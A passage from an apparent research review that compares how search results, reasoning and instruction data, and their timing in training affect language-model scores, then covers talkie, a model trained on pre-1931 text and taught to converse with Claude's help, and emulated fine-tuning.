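Ponkshe and colleagues compared each search-trained model with an ordinary model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computing. Queries and results took up part of the search-trained models' training data, so the one with 3.3 billion weights processed 64.0 billion tokens of document text, while the ordinary one processed 99.8 billion, some of it repeated. The table gives average scores on eight sets of factual questions, with search available to both models. Each cell lists the ordinary model's score first, then the search-trained model's.

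| Weights | After pretraining | After standard fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with many searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 / 24.8 | 16.5 / 22.2 | 22.4 / 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 / 30.3 | 20.4 / 27.8 | 33.1 / 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 / 32.0 | 27.5 / 33.7 | 36.9 / 39.4 |

The first column exaggerates the benefit because the ordinary models had never seen a search result in the middle of a text. In the other two columns, which use a different marking method, both kinds of model had the same practice. The search-trained models still led, but by only 2.5 to 3.8 points when the fine-tuning included many searches. That fine-tuning lasted only 33 weight updates, so more training might close the remaining gap.

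Much of the largest search-trained model's advantage seems to come from writing better queries. When a stronger model wrote the queries for both kinds of model, the search-trained models still did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion weights, but the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion.

After pretraining, the search-trained model of 3.3 billion weights did worse than the ordinary one on eight general tests without search, averaging 53.5 per cent against 56.0. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of model performed similarly on these tests. Some of the initial gap must come from the search-trained model having read fewer documents. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only two searches per document, the gap almost disappeared, but the benefit on factual questions also shrank.

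An experiment with 360-million-weight models shows more directly how a model can come to rely on search results instead of memory. One model was trained with search results that were summaries of the training document itself and always contained the fact that came next. Its perplexity on new documents was 5.03 with such summaries and 10.17 without them, compared with 7.57 for a model trained on plain documents. When the training used realistic search results, which often lack that fact, perplexity without search was 7.96, only slightly worse than for the plain-document model.

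Ponkshe and colleagues also altered pages to support a wrong value, such as 1889 for the year of Einstein's birth. After both kinds of model had gone through the search-heavy fine-tuning on conversations, the false pages moved the search-trained models further towards the wrong value than the ordinary ones at every size. Before fine-tuning, the false pages had swayed both about equally, so early training with searches did not by itself make a model easier to mislead. The same readiness to follow search results helps when a fact has changed since training.

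## Instruction and reasoning data placed early or late

Most developers don't choose between a pretraining stage made entirely of questions and one with almost none. They have a limited stock of instructions and worked solutions, and they decide how much of it to put into pretraining, how much into the last phase of pretraining, and how much to keep for fine-tuning. A fair test would move the same data along the schedule and compare the finished models. Few experiments do exactly that, because researchers usually add early data on top of the later data instead of taking it from there. (A later section covers the timing of safety data.)

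### Reasoning data from the first step

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. One was trained only on web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers replaced a fifth of that text. The questions and answers came from a large, varied collection of uneven quality (336 billion tokens) for one model, from a small, carefully built collection (1.2 million examples with long solutions by strong models) for another, and from both collections for the third.

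Akter and colleagues paired each kind of pretraining with different kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives average scores after pretraining and after fine-tuning on the careful collection. The tests after fine-tuning are harder, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, then twice as much fine-tuning data | – | 34.0 |
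| Small, careful collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the benefit was mostly in mathematics, where the large collection raised the score from 47.2 to 75.6. Scores for everyday reasoning and reading comprehension differed by little more than a point across the four models.

The second row shows whether a model pretrained without reasoning data can catch up when given twice as much fine-tuning data. It gained 4 points but still scored 3 points below the weakest model that had reasoning data in pretraining and 17 below the best. Akter and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points, apparently because their starting figure of 26.6 is an average over several fine-tuning sets. They conclude that fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining.

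That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The early starters were trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining and then had the same fine-tuning as the late starter. Akter and colleagues didn't hold the total budget fixed, although they described the problem as dividing a fixed budget between the two stages. Their result shows that adding a great deal of reasoning data early helps more than doubling the fine-tuning data, but not that a given example helps more early than late. The late starter's score was also still rising when the test stopped.

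The small collection's weak results in pretraining have a similar problem. If it filled a fifth of the training text, each example would have to account for about 167,000 tokens, far more than any of the answers contain. The model must have trained on the same examples many times, so the comparison reflects differences in repetition and variety as well as in care and quantity.

### Which part of the lead is ability

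Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the late starter and to the early starter, the model trained on both collections. The late starter averaged 37.9 per cent on eight tests and the early starter 56.7. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they scored 12.3 and 45.2 per cent, a difference of about ten problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, they scored only 28.2 and 31.7 per cent.

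The lead was 21 points after fine-tuning and 19 after reinforcement learning, and the two averages cover different tests. These matched figures don't clearly support the paper's claim that the lead widens at every stage.

Some of the early starter's lead also seems to come from how the models answer. Between the end of pretraining and the end of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its average score on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro rose from 54 to 65 per cent, while the late starter's fell from 47 to 39. The prompts differed between the stages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the late starter probably did worse because it handled long reasoning badly, having been trained on so little of it before fine-tuning, and not because post-training erased that much of its knowledge.

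The choice of fine-tuning data also had large effects. Akter and colleagues took the model pretrained on the varied collection and fine-tuned it on that collection again, and it scored 32.8 on average. Doubling the amount of fine-tuning data raised the average only to 33.0 and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. When they kept only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, the average rose to 42.7 and the mathematics score went from 28.4 to 61.0, but the score for following instructions fell from 57.6 to 39.9. The model had probably read much of this material in pretraining, so fine-tuning on the long answers mainly taught it to write at length, which is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But the four models scored very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, so how well long reasoning works still depends heavily on pretraining.

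In the first table, adding the careful collection to the varied one made no difference to scores after pretraining but raised them by 4 points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. A simpler possible explanation is that the added examples came from the collection they later used for fine-tuning, so the model was going over familiar material. In either case, a test straight after pretraining would have made the extra data look useless.

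### What survives the next round of training

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) did hold the total fixed, and they added a third stage in which somebody else fine-tunes the released model for a different purpose. They trained their main model, which has 135 million weights, on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a collection of text about music, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry. They measured its loss on unseen music text before the chemistry stage (the immediate loss) and after it (the retained loss).

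In the fixed-total experiment, every model was trained on the music collection once. Feng and colleagues shuffled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it into the web text and kept the rest for a separate music stage. They repeated this with collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. At all three sizes, moving more music into pretraining worsened the immediate loss but improved the retained loss.

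A developer who tests such a model just before release would therefore keep all the music for the separate stage, and users who fine-tuned the model would get the version that forgets most. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the music between early training and the separate stage. But they also report that retention kept improving as more of the music was moved earlier, so the case for splitting it seems to depend on how much a developer cares about the immediate result.

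In a second experiment, the music stage ran until the loss stopped improving. The immediate loss was then nearly the same regardless of how much music was in the pretraining data, but the models with more early music still retained more after further training. This experiment doesn't isolate timing, because those models also trained on more music in total. It does show the problem with testing immediately after the music stage. Two sets of weights can predict music equally well while relying on different internal features, and only further training reveals which of those features it will overwrite.

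### Why early features last longer

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a toy network that has two layers and simply multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Along each independent direction, or feature, the strength of the network's response is a product *ab*, with one number from each layer. Take a feature that only music text uses, with a correct strength of β. In simplified form, training changes the two numbers at rates proportional to

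$$\frac{da}{dt} = \alpha\, b\,(\beta - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \alpha\, a\,(\beta - ab)$$

where α is the share of music in the training text. If pretraining contains no music, α is zero and the feature never develops. If it contains a little, tiny starting values of *a* and *b* grow exponentially at a rate of αβ, so a small share can be enough when β is large.

Suppose the separate music stage begins with *a* and *b* both at zero. Both rates are then zero, and no amount of music will create the feature. The network can improve on music only by altering features that it also uses for other text. Chemistry training changes those shared features again, and the improvement on music is lost. A network that formed the music feature in pretraining keeps it, because chemistry text never activates the feature and so doesn't change it.

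Real networks don't start from exact zeros, so a separate stage can presumably build some new features, and the theory can't predict how large the benefit is. Still, the theory resembles Kaplan and colleagues' explanation for lost facts, in which new facts do the most damage to old ones that share their storage.

The benefit also appeared when Feng and colleagues replaced music with FLAN, a large collection of instructions with answers, and when they trained models with 1 billion weights. They compared the best trade-offs each kind of model could reach across many training settings. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of data tested with the small model. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped further. So did mixing 1 per cent of web text into the second stage, though at 1 billion weights this did less to preserve performance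 on the second-stage data.

However, the fixed-total test used only music, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of seeing instruction data early from the effect of seeing more of it. All the results measure loss, and nobody checked whether the models could still follow an instruction after the chemistry stage or tried reinforcement learning as the third stage.

### Instructions in the last phase of pretraining

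Many developers now add instructions near the end of pretraining, as the Olmo team did at midtraining. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, measured how this affects test scores. They work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and their Index model has 1.9 billion weights and was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. They trained two branches from the same intermediate version for another 50,000 steps while the learning rate fell. Both branches were trained on web text with a high concentration of books, papers and encyclopaedias. In one, 7 per cent of the text was instruction data, or roughly 14 billion tokens at the model's usual batch size.

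| Test | No instructions | 7% instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in English (MMLU) | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval) | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| School science, easy (ARC) | 61.6 | 78.9 |
| School science, hard (ARC) | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| Continuing a description (HellaSwag) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

The 7-point gain on MMLU could mean that the instructions taught the model new facts, or that they taught it how to answer exam questions. The second explanation fits the rest of the table better. The largest gain was on easy school science, most of which a model trained on trillions of tokens has very probably already seen. The only score that fell was on HellaSwag, which tests continuing a passage, a skill the model practises when it trains on documents.

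Bilibili also released two full versions of Index that differ in the same way, but there the HellaSwag score rose, from 62.6 without instructions to 80.7 with them. A change in stored knowledge alone could hardly lower the score by 5 points in one comparison and raise it by 18 in the other. The scoring method may explain the difference. For multiple-choice tests like this one, Li and colleagues scored each model twice, once by comparing the probabilities of the written-out options and once by comparing those of the option letters, and reported the higher score. The second method can greatly raise the score of a model that has learned to answer with a letter, but may not help one trained mostly on documents.

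The gain in mathematics is more ambiguous, because the model has to write out a solution and worked examples may well teach it a method it didn't have. Li and colleagues describe the overall effect as inflation of benchmark scores, and they released both versions so that others could account for it.

An earlier episode in the same training run suggests that the raw scores can be misleading. For the first trillion tokens, Index scored about 26 per cent on MMLU, barely better than chance. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the score rose to about 33 per cent, though the mixture of texts hadn't changed. Li and colleagues can't explain the jump. The model may have learned at that point to choose among lettered options, since it seems unlikely that it stored almost no relevant facts in the first trillion tokens and then a great many in the next 200 billion.

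### Scores after equal fine-tuning

To separate knowledge from familiarity with the format, a researcher could fine-tune both Index branches on the same questions and test them again. If the gap closed, the instructions had mostly taught the format. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) tried something similar with encoders, which are models that fill in blanks. Developers normally fine-tune encoders before use.

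In preliminary experiments, Park and colleagues changed the mixture of texts from stage to stage, as developers of chat models do, and then fine-tuned the models. Changing the mixture barely affected the scores after fine-tuning. They suspect that the schedule alters which tokens a model tends to predict, and therefore its apparent score before fine-tuning, but has little effect on the linguistic knowledge that fine-tuning draws on. They give no figures for this hypothesis, and linguistic knowledge isn't the same as knowledge of facts.

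A related comparison used six multiple-choice tests on versions of a 1.3-billion-weight encoder from different points in a very long pretraining run. With five worked examples in the prompt, later versions did better than earlier ones. After instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions, the scores levelled off, so a short round of tuning could supply much of the apparent progress. But the scores of SmolLM2, an ordinary next-token model with 1.7 billion weights, kept rising with more pretraining even after instruction tuning. Familiarity with the multiple-choice format therefore explains only part of the progress in the kind of model that people converse with.

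Giving models the same fine-tuning doesn't always remove the advantage of having practised a similar task. Park and colleagues took an encoder with 150 million weights and trained it for another 100 billion tokens on a new task, spotting which words in a passage another model had replaced. This raised its fine-tuned score on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English, from 61.6 to 71.5, but raised its average on the other tests in the same set by only half a point. Both the training task and CoLA involve judging whether words belong where they are, so late practice on one carried over to the other.

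Akter's models that trained on reasoning data early stayed ahead after the same fine-tuning as the others, so the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data probably did more than familiarize them with the format. Nobody has shown the same for the 14 billion tokens of instructions in Index.

### The falling learning rate

The learning rate falls during training, so if moving text to the end improves a model's score, the gain may come from the learning rate at that point rather than from the order. The Index model was trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run, with the rate falling only over the last 400 billion tokens. Many other developers lower the rate gradually along a cosine curve. In a small trial, Li and colleagues found that the two schedules led to almost the same final loss. The schedule mattered when they raised the share of books, papers and other selected text over the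 last tenth of training. With the constant-then-falling schedule, this change gave the best average score of the four combinations they tried, 38.1 per cent on tests where guessing gives 25. With the cosine schedule, the same change made the model slightly worse.

A cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak learning rate has already dropped to about 12 per cent of the peak when the last tenth of training begins, while the other schedule is still at its peak. Li and colleagues conjecture that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture, and that the learning rate under the cosine schedule is by then too low for it to do so.

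The training algorithm also erodes what the model learned earlier. AdamW, which Li and colleagues and most other developers use, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step before it adds the new adjustment. By the end of training, the adjustment from batch *i* therefore counts in proportion to

$$\eta_i \prod_{j>i} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is a constant called weight decay. The first factor is small for the last batches, because the learning rate has almost reached zero. The product is small for early batches, because thousands of later steps have shrunk their contribution. With Index's settings, an adjustment made during the constant phase loses half its size about every 55 billion tokens. If the learning rate then falls in a straight line, the batches that count most come about 180 billion tokens before the end. This overstates how much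 a model forgets, since later text of the same kind keeps renewing whatever is useful.

Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the effect directly by running a finished model over its training batches in their original order and plotting its loss on each one. Where this curve dips, the model retained the text especially well. They found that they could predict the curve before training, using weights like those in the formula, and that models did better when the best text fell in a dip. When the learning rate schedule ends near zero, the last few batches are a poor place for valuable text.

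### Stages or a mixture

Order can also matter within fine-tuning. In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 3 million "foundational" instructions, covering mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 300,000 conversational ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Conversation | Mathematics, code and exams |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational only | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| Conversational only | 23.8 | 43.9 |
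| Both, shuffled together | 22.3 | 50.9 |
| Foundational, then conversational | 25.5 | 52.0 |

Training in two stages beat training on the shuffled mixture on both measures. The paper interprets this as a sign that stronger foundations improve conversation. But the shuffled model also had the foundational training, and it did worse at conversation than the model trained on conversations alone. Foundational examples outnumbered conversations by ten to one throughout the mixture, whereas the two-stage model finished on conversations only. Its advantage may simply come from having practised most recently what the test measures. Running the stages in reverse order would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody did so. The stages also aren't fully separate in the final version of the dataset, where the first includes 1.2 million conversational instructions to smooth the change.

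Park and colleagues found a case where mixing two kinds of training text worked better than using them in stages. Encoders trained with few words hidden are better at classifying text, and those trained with many hidden are better at document search. Training that began with half the words hidden and ended with 6 per cent hidden scored 88.8 on classification and 43.9 on search. Hiding 6 per cent throughout scored 89.5 and 43.5, and hiding half throughout scored 87.5 and 45.0. The staged model had therefore kept little of the search advantage expected from its early training. Putting both kinds of text in every batch, with a separate output layer for each, scored 89.4 and 45.1, which nearly matched or slightly exceeded the best of the other results on each task.

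### A first stage without facts

An early training stage can help even when it teaches nothing about the world. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained models on strings from artificial formal languages, such as sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching close. They then trained the models on ordinary text. A model with 1 billion weights reached the same loss with a third fewer tokens than one trained without the first stage. Some attention heads that formed during the first stage remained important for handling English grammar.

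Brackets contain no facts or questions, so the benefit must come from learning to track relations between distant parts of a text. Zucchet and colleagues saw a comparable benefit when they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the new model began to learn biographies without the usual delay. Early reasoning data may help partly for the same reason, because a worked solution repeatedly refers back to earlier steps, and a model that learns to follow those references early can use the skill throughout the rest of its training.

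### Position and memorisation

The best-known evidence against the importance of order comes from Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same text in the same order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) counted a passage as memorised if a model given its first 32 tokens reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread through training almost as evenly as chance would spread them, whereas they would cluster towards the end if models memorised recent text best. Biderman and colleagues concluded that a developer can't keep a model from memorising a sensitive passage by moving it to the beginning or the end of training.

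This seems to conflict with the re-evaluation curves and with the findings on late memorisation that the Olmo developers cite. But re-evaluation curves measure small changes in loss on all text, while the Pythia count includes only passages that a model can recite word for word. Many of those passages, such as licences and standard notices, recur throughout the web data used for training, so they have no single position in the training order.

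The experiments with biographies and film articles showed that a model can recite a passage and still be unable to answer questions about it. Where data is placed in training could therefore affect which facts a model can give in an answer, even if it has little effect on which passages the model memorises.

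## talkie: a model that read only pre-1931 text and then learned to converse

When an ordinary chat model states a fact, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model learned it from a document or a conversation, because both describe the same modern world. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model whose training documents and conversations date from almost a century apart. It has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. It then learned to converse with the help of two current Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. If talkie can describe something that happened after 1930, either the historical collection included later text by mistake or the fact came from a modern model.

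### The historical collection and its leaks

The collection stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. The texts had to be transcribed from paper, and the software usually used for old documents makes many errors. In controlled experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions reached 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised that to about 70 per cent. Newer systems that use a language model to read the page are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they insert modern facts, which can contaminate the historical model before conversation training begins.

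Other leaks come from misdated documents and from old books with later introductions or footnotes. The developers filtered the collection with a classifier for anachronistic sequences of words, but talkie still has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. One version could also name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936. (Levine and colleagues attribute that answer to the 13-billion-weight model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-weight version in another.) The answer has Roosevelt's presidency ending in 1937, when only his first term ended, and dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years late. Claude would be unlikely to teach either error, which suggests that the answer came from old documents.

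In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of similar leaks in TypewriterLM, their model with 7.24 billion weights and a cut-off of 1913. An early version could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source is a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. Library records often give every volume in a series the date of the first, so a filter that relies on them lets later volumes through.

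Leaked facts don't always appear in talkie's answers. In a reply reprinted in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, talkie described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it warned that a spark could still set Europe alight. It apparently had some facts about that war in its weights but couldn't retrieve them when asked about the future, much as the biography models could recite facts but couldn't give them in answer to a question.

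### Surprise, a modern twin and Python

In an early study of how well such a model can anticipate the future, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise in bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Unfamiliar names and vocabulary could account for some of the rise. When Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1, a modern model, its scores stayed fairly flat across the centuries, so recent events aren't harder to predict for a model trained on text about them.

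The developers also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. This model did better on average, although the two were similar on language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different range of subjects in talkie's training text explain some of the remaining gap.

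The wording of the tests may also favour the twin. Luo and colleagues took everyday passages from HellaSwag and had a model rewrite them in older English. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, scored 66.2 per cent on the original passages and 54.0 on the rewritten ones, while TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0. The talkie base model scored 51.2 per cent on the modern wording and 52.3 on the old, which is not a significant difference.

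Programming is a harder test, because no document from before 1931 could have taught the model Python. Levine and colleagues put examples of Python functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

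Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model could also produce that answer once in 100 attempts by copying a nearby example and varying it slightly.

### Three steps of conversation training

To teach talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues began with historical books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopaedias. Each entry in these books answers an implied question, so the developers turned the entries into instructions with answers and fine-tuned the base model on them in a simple chat format. They avoided existing instruction datasets, which would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how a chatbot should behave.

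A reply reprinted in Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) clearly shows the effect of this training. The reply explains how a gentleman should call on a lady, and limits him to one visit a fortnight in winter and one a month in summer.

A modern model could have influenced talkie only slightly at this step. Levine and colleagues don't say how they produced the instructions, so a modern model may have affected the kinds of request talkie was trained to answer. But the material for the answers, including any facts, came from the old books.

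In the second step, the developers generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise a document, provide information or continue a conversation. talkie wrote the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and the developers trained talkie with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, its standard loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

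where *p* is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen reference copy, β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to that copy, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Talkie writes both replies, and Claude affects only which one counts as $y_w$. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. Levine and colleagues don't report how many choices they used, but even 100,000 would carry at most about 12 kilobytes. The choices can therefore transmit few facts, but they transmit taste effectively because the same preferences can show in every choice. Facts could still enter through the prompts. If a document to be summarised mentions an event after 1930, a good summary will mention it too, and training will make that summary more likely.

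Claude's average rating of talkie's replies to a separate set of prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this step. Because Claude was also used to train talkie, part of the rise may reflect Claude's particular preferences.

Finally, Levine and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 converse with talkie and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of the conversations. Facts could pass from Claude to talkie more easily at this stage, because the training text now included Claude's own words. The developers don't describe the loss or how they chose the conversations. If the loss counted only talkie's turns, as is usual, talkie wasn't trained to reproduce what Claude wrote, but it would still have been trained on any reply that repeated a fact Claude had just mentioned.

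Talkie's developers describe it as a conversation partner made without modern chat transcripts. This is accurate in that they used no existing chat datasets, but it is generous because Claude wrote half of each conversation in the last stage of training. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, concluded that the chat version "isn't entirely pure". He is interested in models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text, but his objection applies equally to using talkie to test where a model's behaviour comes from.

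### Recall before and after learning to converse

Luo and colleagues tested how many facts the chat versions of several historical models could give from before and after the cut-off. They described 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025 to each model and asked what each event was and when it happened. Strict marking required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while lenient marking required only the detail.

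| Model | Source of the conversation training | Before cut-off, strict | Before cut-off, lenient | After cut-off, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | – | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | Old reference works, Claude's judgements, chats with Claude | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | – | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | Answers in the words of pre-1913 texts | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.3% |
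| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | Answers in the words of pre-1913 texts | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat | Answers written freely by modern models | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Conversations generated with modern models | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Conversation training raised the number of older events that talkie could both date and describe from about 21 to 248 out of 719. For events after 1930, the number rose only from about 3 to 9 out of 1,025, even with lenient marking. If Claude had supplied the facts, talkie would probably have improved much more on the later events, since Claude knows them just as well. The base model had probably stored many of the older facts already but hadn't learned to give them in answer to a question.

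This test of Claude's influence is imperfect. The developers may have kept later events out of the prompts and chats, in which case talkie could have learned about earlier events from Claude without this test detecting it. talkie may also have learned some facts directly from the encyclopaedias used in the first step.

Luo and colleagues restricted the wording of the answers they used to train TypewriterLM. Apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", every word had to come from the historical passage on which the answer was based. Training on 1,030 such examples more than tripled the number of older events about which the model could add a correct detail. Recall can therefore improve a great deal even when the training answers don't contain a modern model's wording.

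The surprise scores also suggest that talkie learned few modern facts from conversation training. In Luo's version of that test, the base model needed 1.41 times as many bits per byte for events after the cut-off as for earlier ones, and the chat version needed 1.42 times as many. That ratio should have fallen if conversation training had taught talkie much about the later twentieth century.

GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion weights, was trained on answers that modern models had written freely, so modern facts could leak into it much more easily. It still showed knowledge of only two or three of the 1,246 events after its cut-off. But it also recalled few of the earlier events, so modern facts may have leaked in without showing up in its answers.

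Mr. Chatterbox is weaker still. Trip Venturella trained it on 28,035 British texts from 1837 to 1899, according to Digital Today. AI Beat (2026) reports that it has 340 million weights and was trained on 2.93 billion tokens, or fewer than 9 tokens per weight. talkie had 20 tokens per weight, roughly what a common rule for efficient training recommends. Willison reports that Venturella also used modern models to generate conversations for the chat stage. Yet under strict marking Mr. Chatterbox answered only one of 492 questions correctly, so conversations from better-informed models didn't make up for how little it had learned from reading.

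### Style and attitudes

The modern judge's influence was clearest in the format of the answers. After preference tuning, the earlier 7-billion-weight version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered or bulleted articles familiar from websites. Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

Some of talkie's departures from the style of 1930 don't come from Claude. *Chronologic (2026)*, a test of how well language models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. One likely reason is that it read about a century of text without necessarily learning to tell the decades apart. Duvenaud, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, says that talkie doesn't seem able to work out its own cut-off date. Talkie's description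 of 2026 has steamships taking ten days to sail from London to New York, about twice as long as fast liners took in 1930. *Chronologic* also found that no model is completely free of a style that language models share, but this finding doesn't show how talkie acquired it.

Conversation training also seems to have taught talkie to answer even when it has no relevant information. Willison asked it for an SVG, a modern image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that such a picture had appeared in 1860, described the bird's posture, and attributed the idea to pelicans that fish on horseback by the Rhine.

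Attitudes are harder to trace than facts or lists. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could acquire a preference for owls by training on number sequences written by another model with that preference. The effect relied on the two models having similar base models, and Claude and talkie have very different ones. But a later post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, describes unrelated models passing on favourable views of New York City or Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. Nobody has tested whether talkie picked up attitudes from Claude in this way. Luo and colleagues note that their test of historical events would miss a leak of modern social values.

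### How much depends on the modern judge

talkie is good evidence that a model can converse like an assistant without having read the modern web, apart from a few leaks. It isn't evidence that the assistant's manner can develop from old text alone, because Claude had learned from modern text what a good reply looks like. Baguettotron had a similar dependence, since the models that generated its training questions had already done the reading.

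Talkie's conversational ability is also limited. On IFEval prompts chosen to suit historical models, it followed only 22.6 per cent of the individual instructions under strict marking. The larger TypewriterLM set gave results that weren't significantly different from talkie's on three of the four IFEval measures, so much of this ability may not require Claude's preferences. But TypewriterLM also had help from modern models, as Claude Opus wrote the instructions for its small set of examples and another model filtered the large one.

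Levine and colleagues hope to use their historical base models as judges in future, which would remove Claude from the second step. A developer could also leave the historical model's weights unchanged and combine it with a modern model only while generating text. Another test would be to give the web-trained twin exactly the same conversation training as talkie. If the two chat versions had the same manner, it would more probably come from that training than from anything they had read. However, talkie-lm, the developers' page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the twin only as a base model.

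## Combining one model's knowledge with another model's behaviour

Combining two models' predictions is an option for talkie, and it is also a way to test whether knowledge and behaviour can be separated. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when a large model's pretraining is combined with a small model's fine-tuning, using models from the same family. If knowledge comes from pretraining and behaviour from fine-tuning, the combination should have the large model's knowledge and the small model's behaviour.

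### Emulated fine-tuning

The method needs three models with the same vocabulary: a large base model, a small base model, and a fine-tuned version of the small one. For every possible next token, it multiplies the large base model's probability by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y)\;\frac{p^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

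*y* is a candidate token, *Z* is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and every probability depends on the prompt and the reply so far. A ratio above 1 means fine-tuning made the small model more likely to produce that token. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum. For Llama 2, it adds the difference in log-probability between the 7-billion-weight chat and base models to the log-probability from the 70-billion-weight base model.

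Mitchell and colleagues justify this by treating fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward *r* without straying too far from its base. The solution to that problem has the form

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is now a whole reply, and β sets the penalty for straying. The logarithm of the ratio between the tuned and base models therefore works as a score for replies, and one can apply a score learned by small models to a larger one. (The same ratio appears in the preference-tuning loss for talkie.) The form fits any fine-tuned model, even one trained only by imitation. An exact calculation would rescale over every possible reply, which is impossible in practice, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale one token at a time and accept an approximation.

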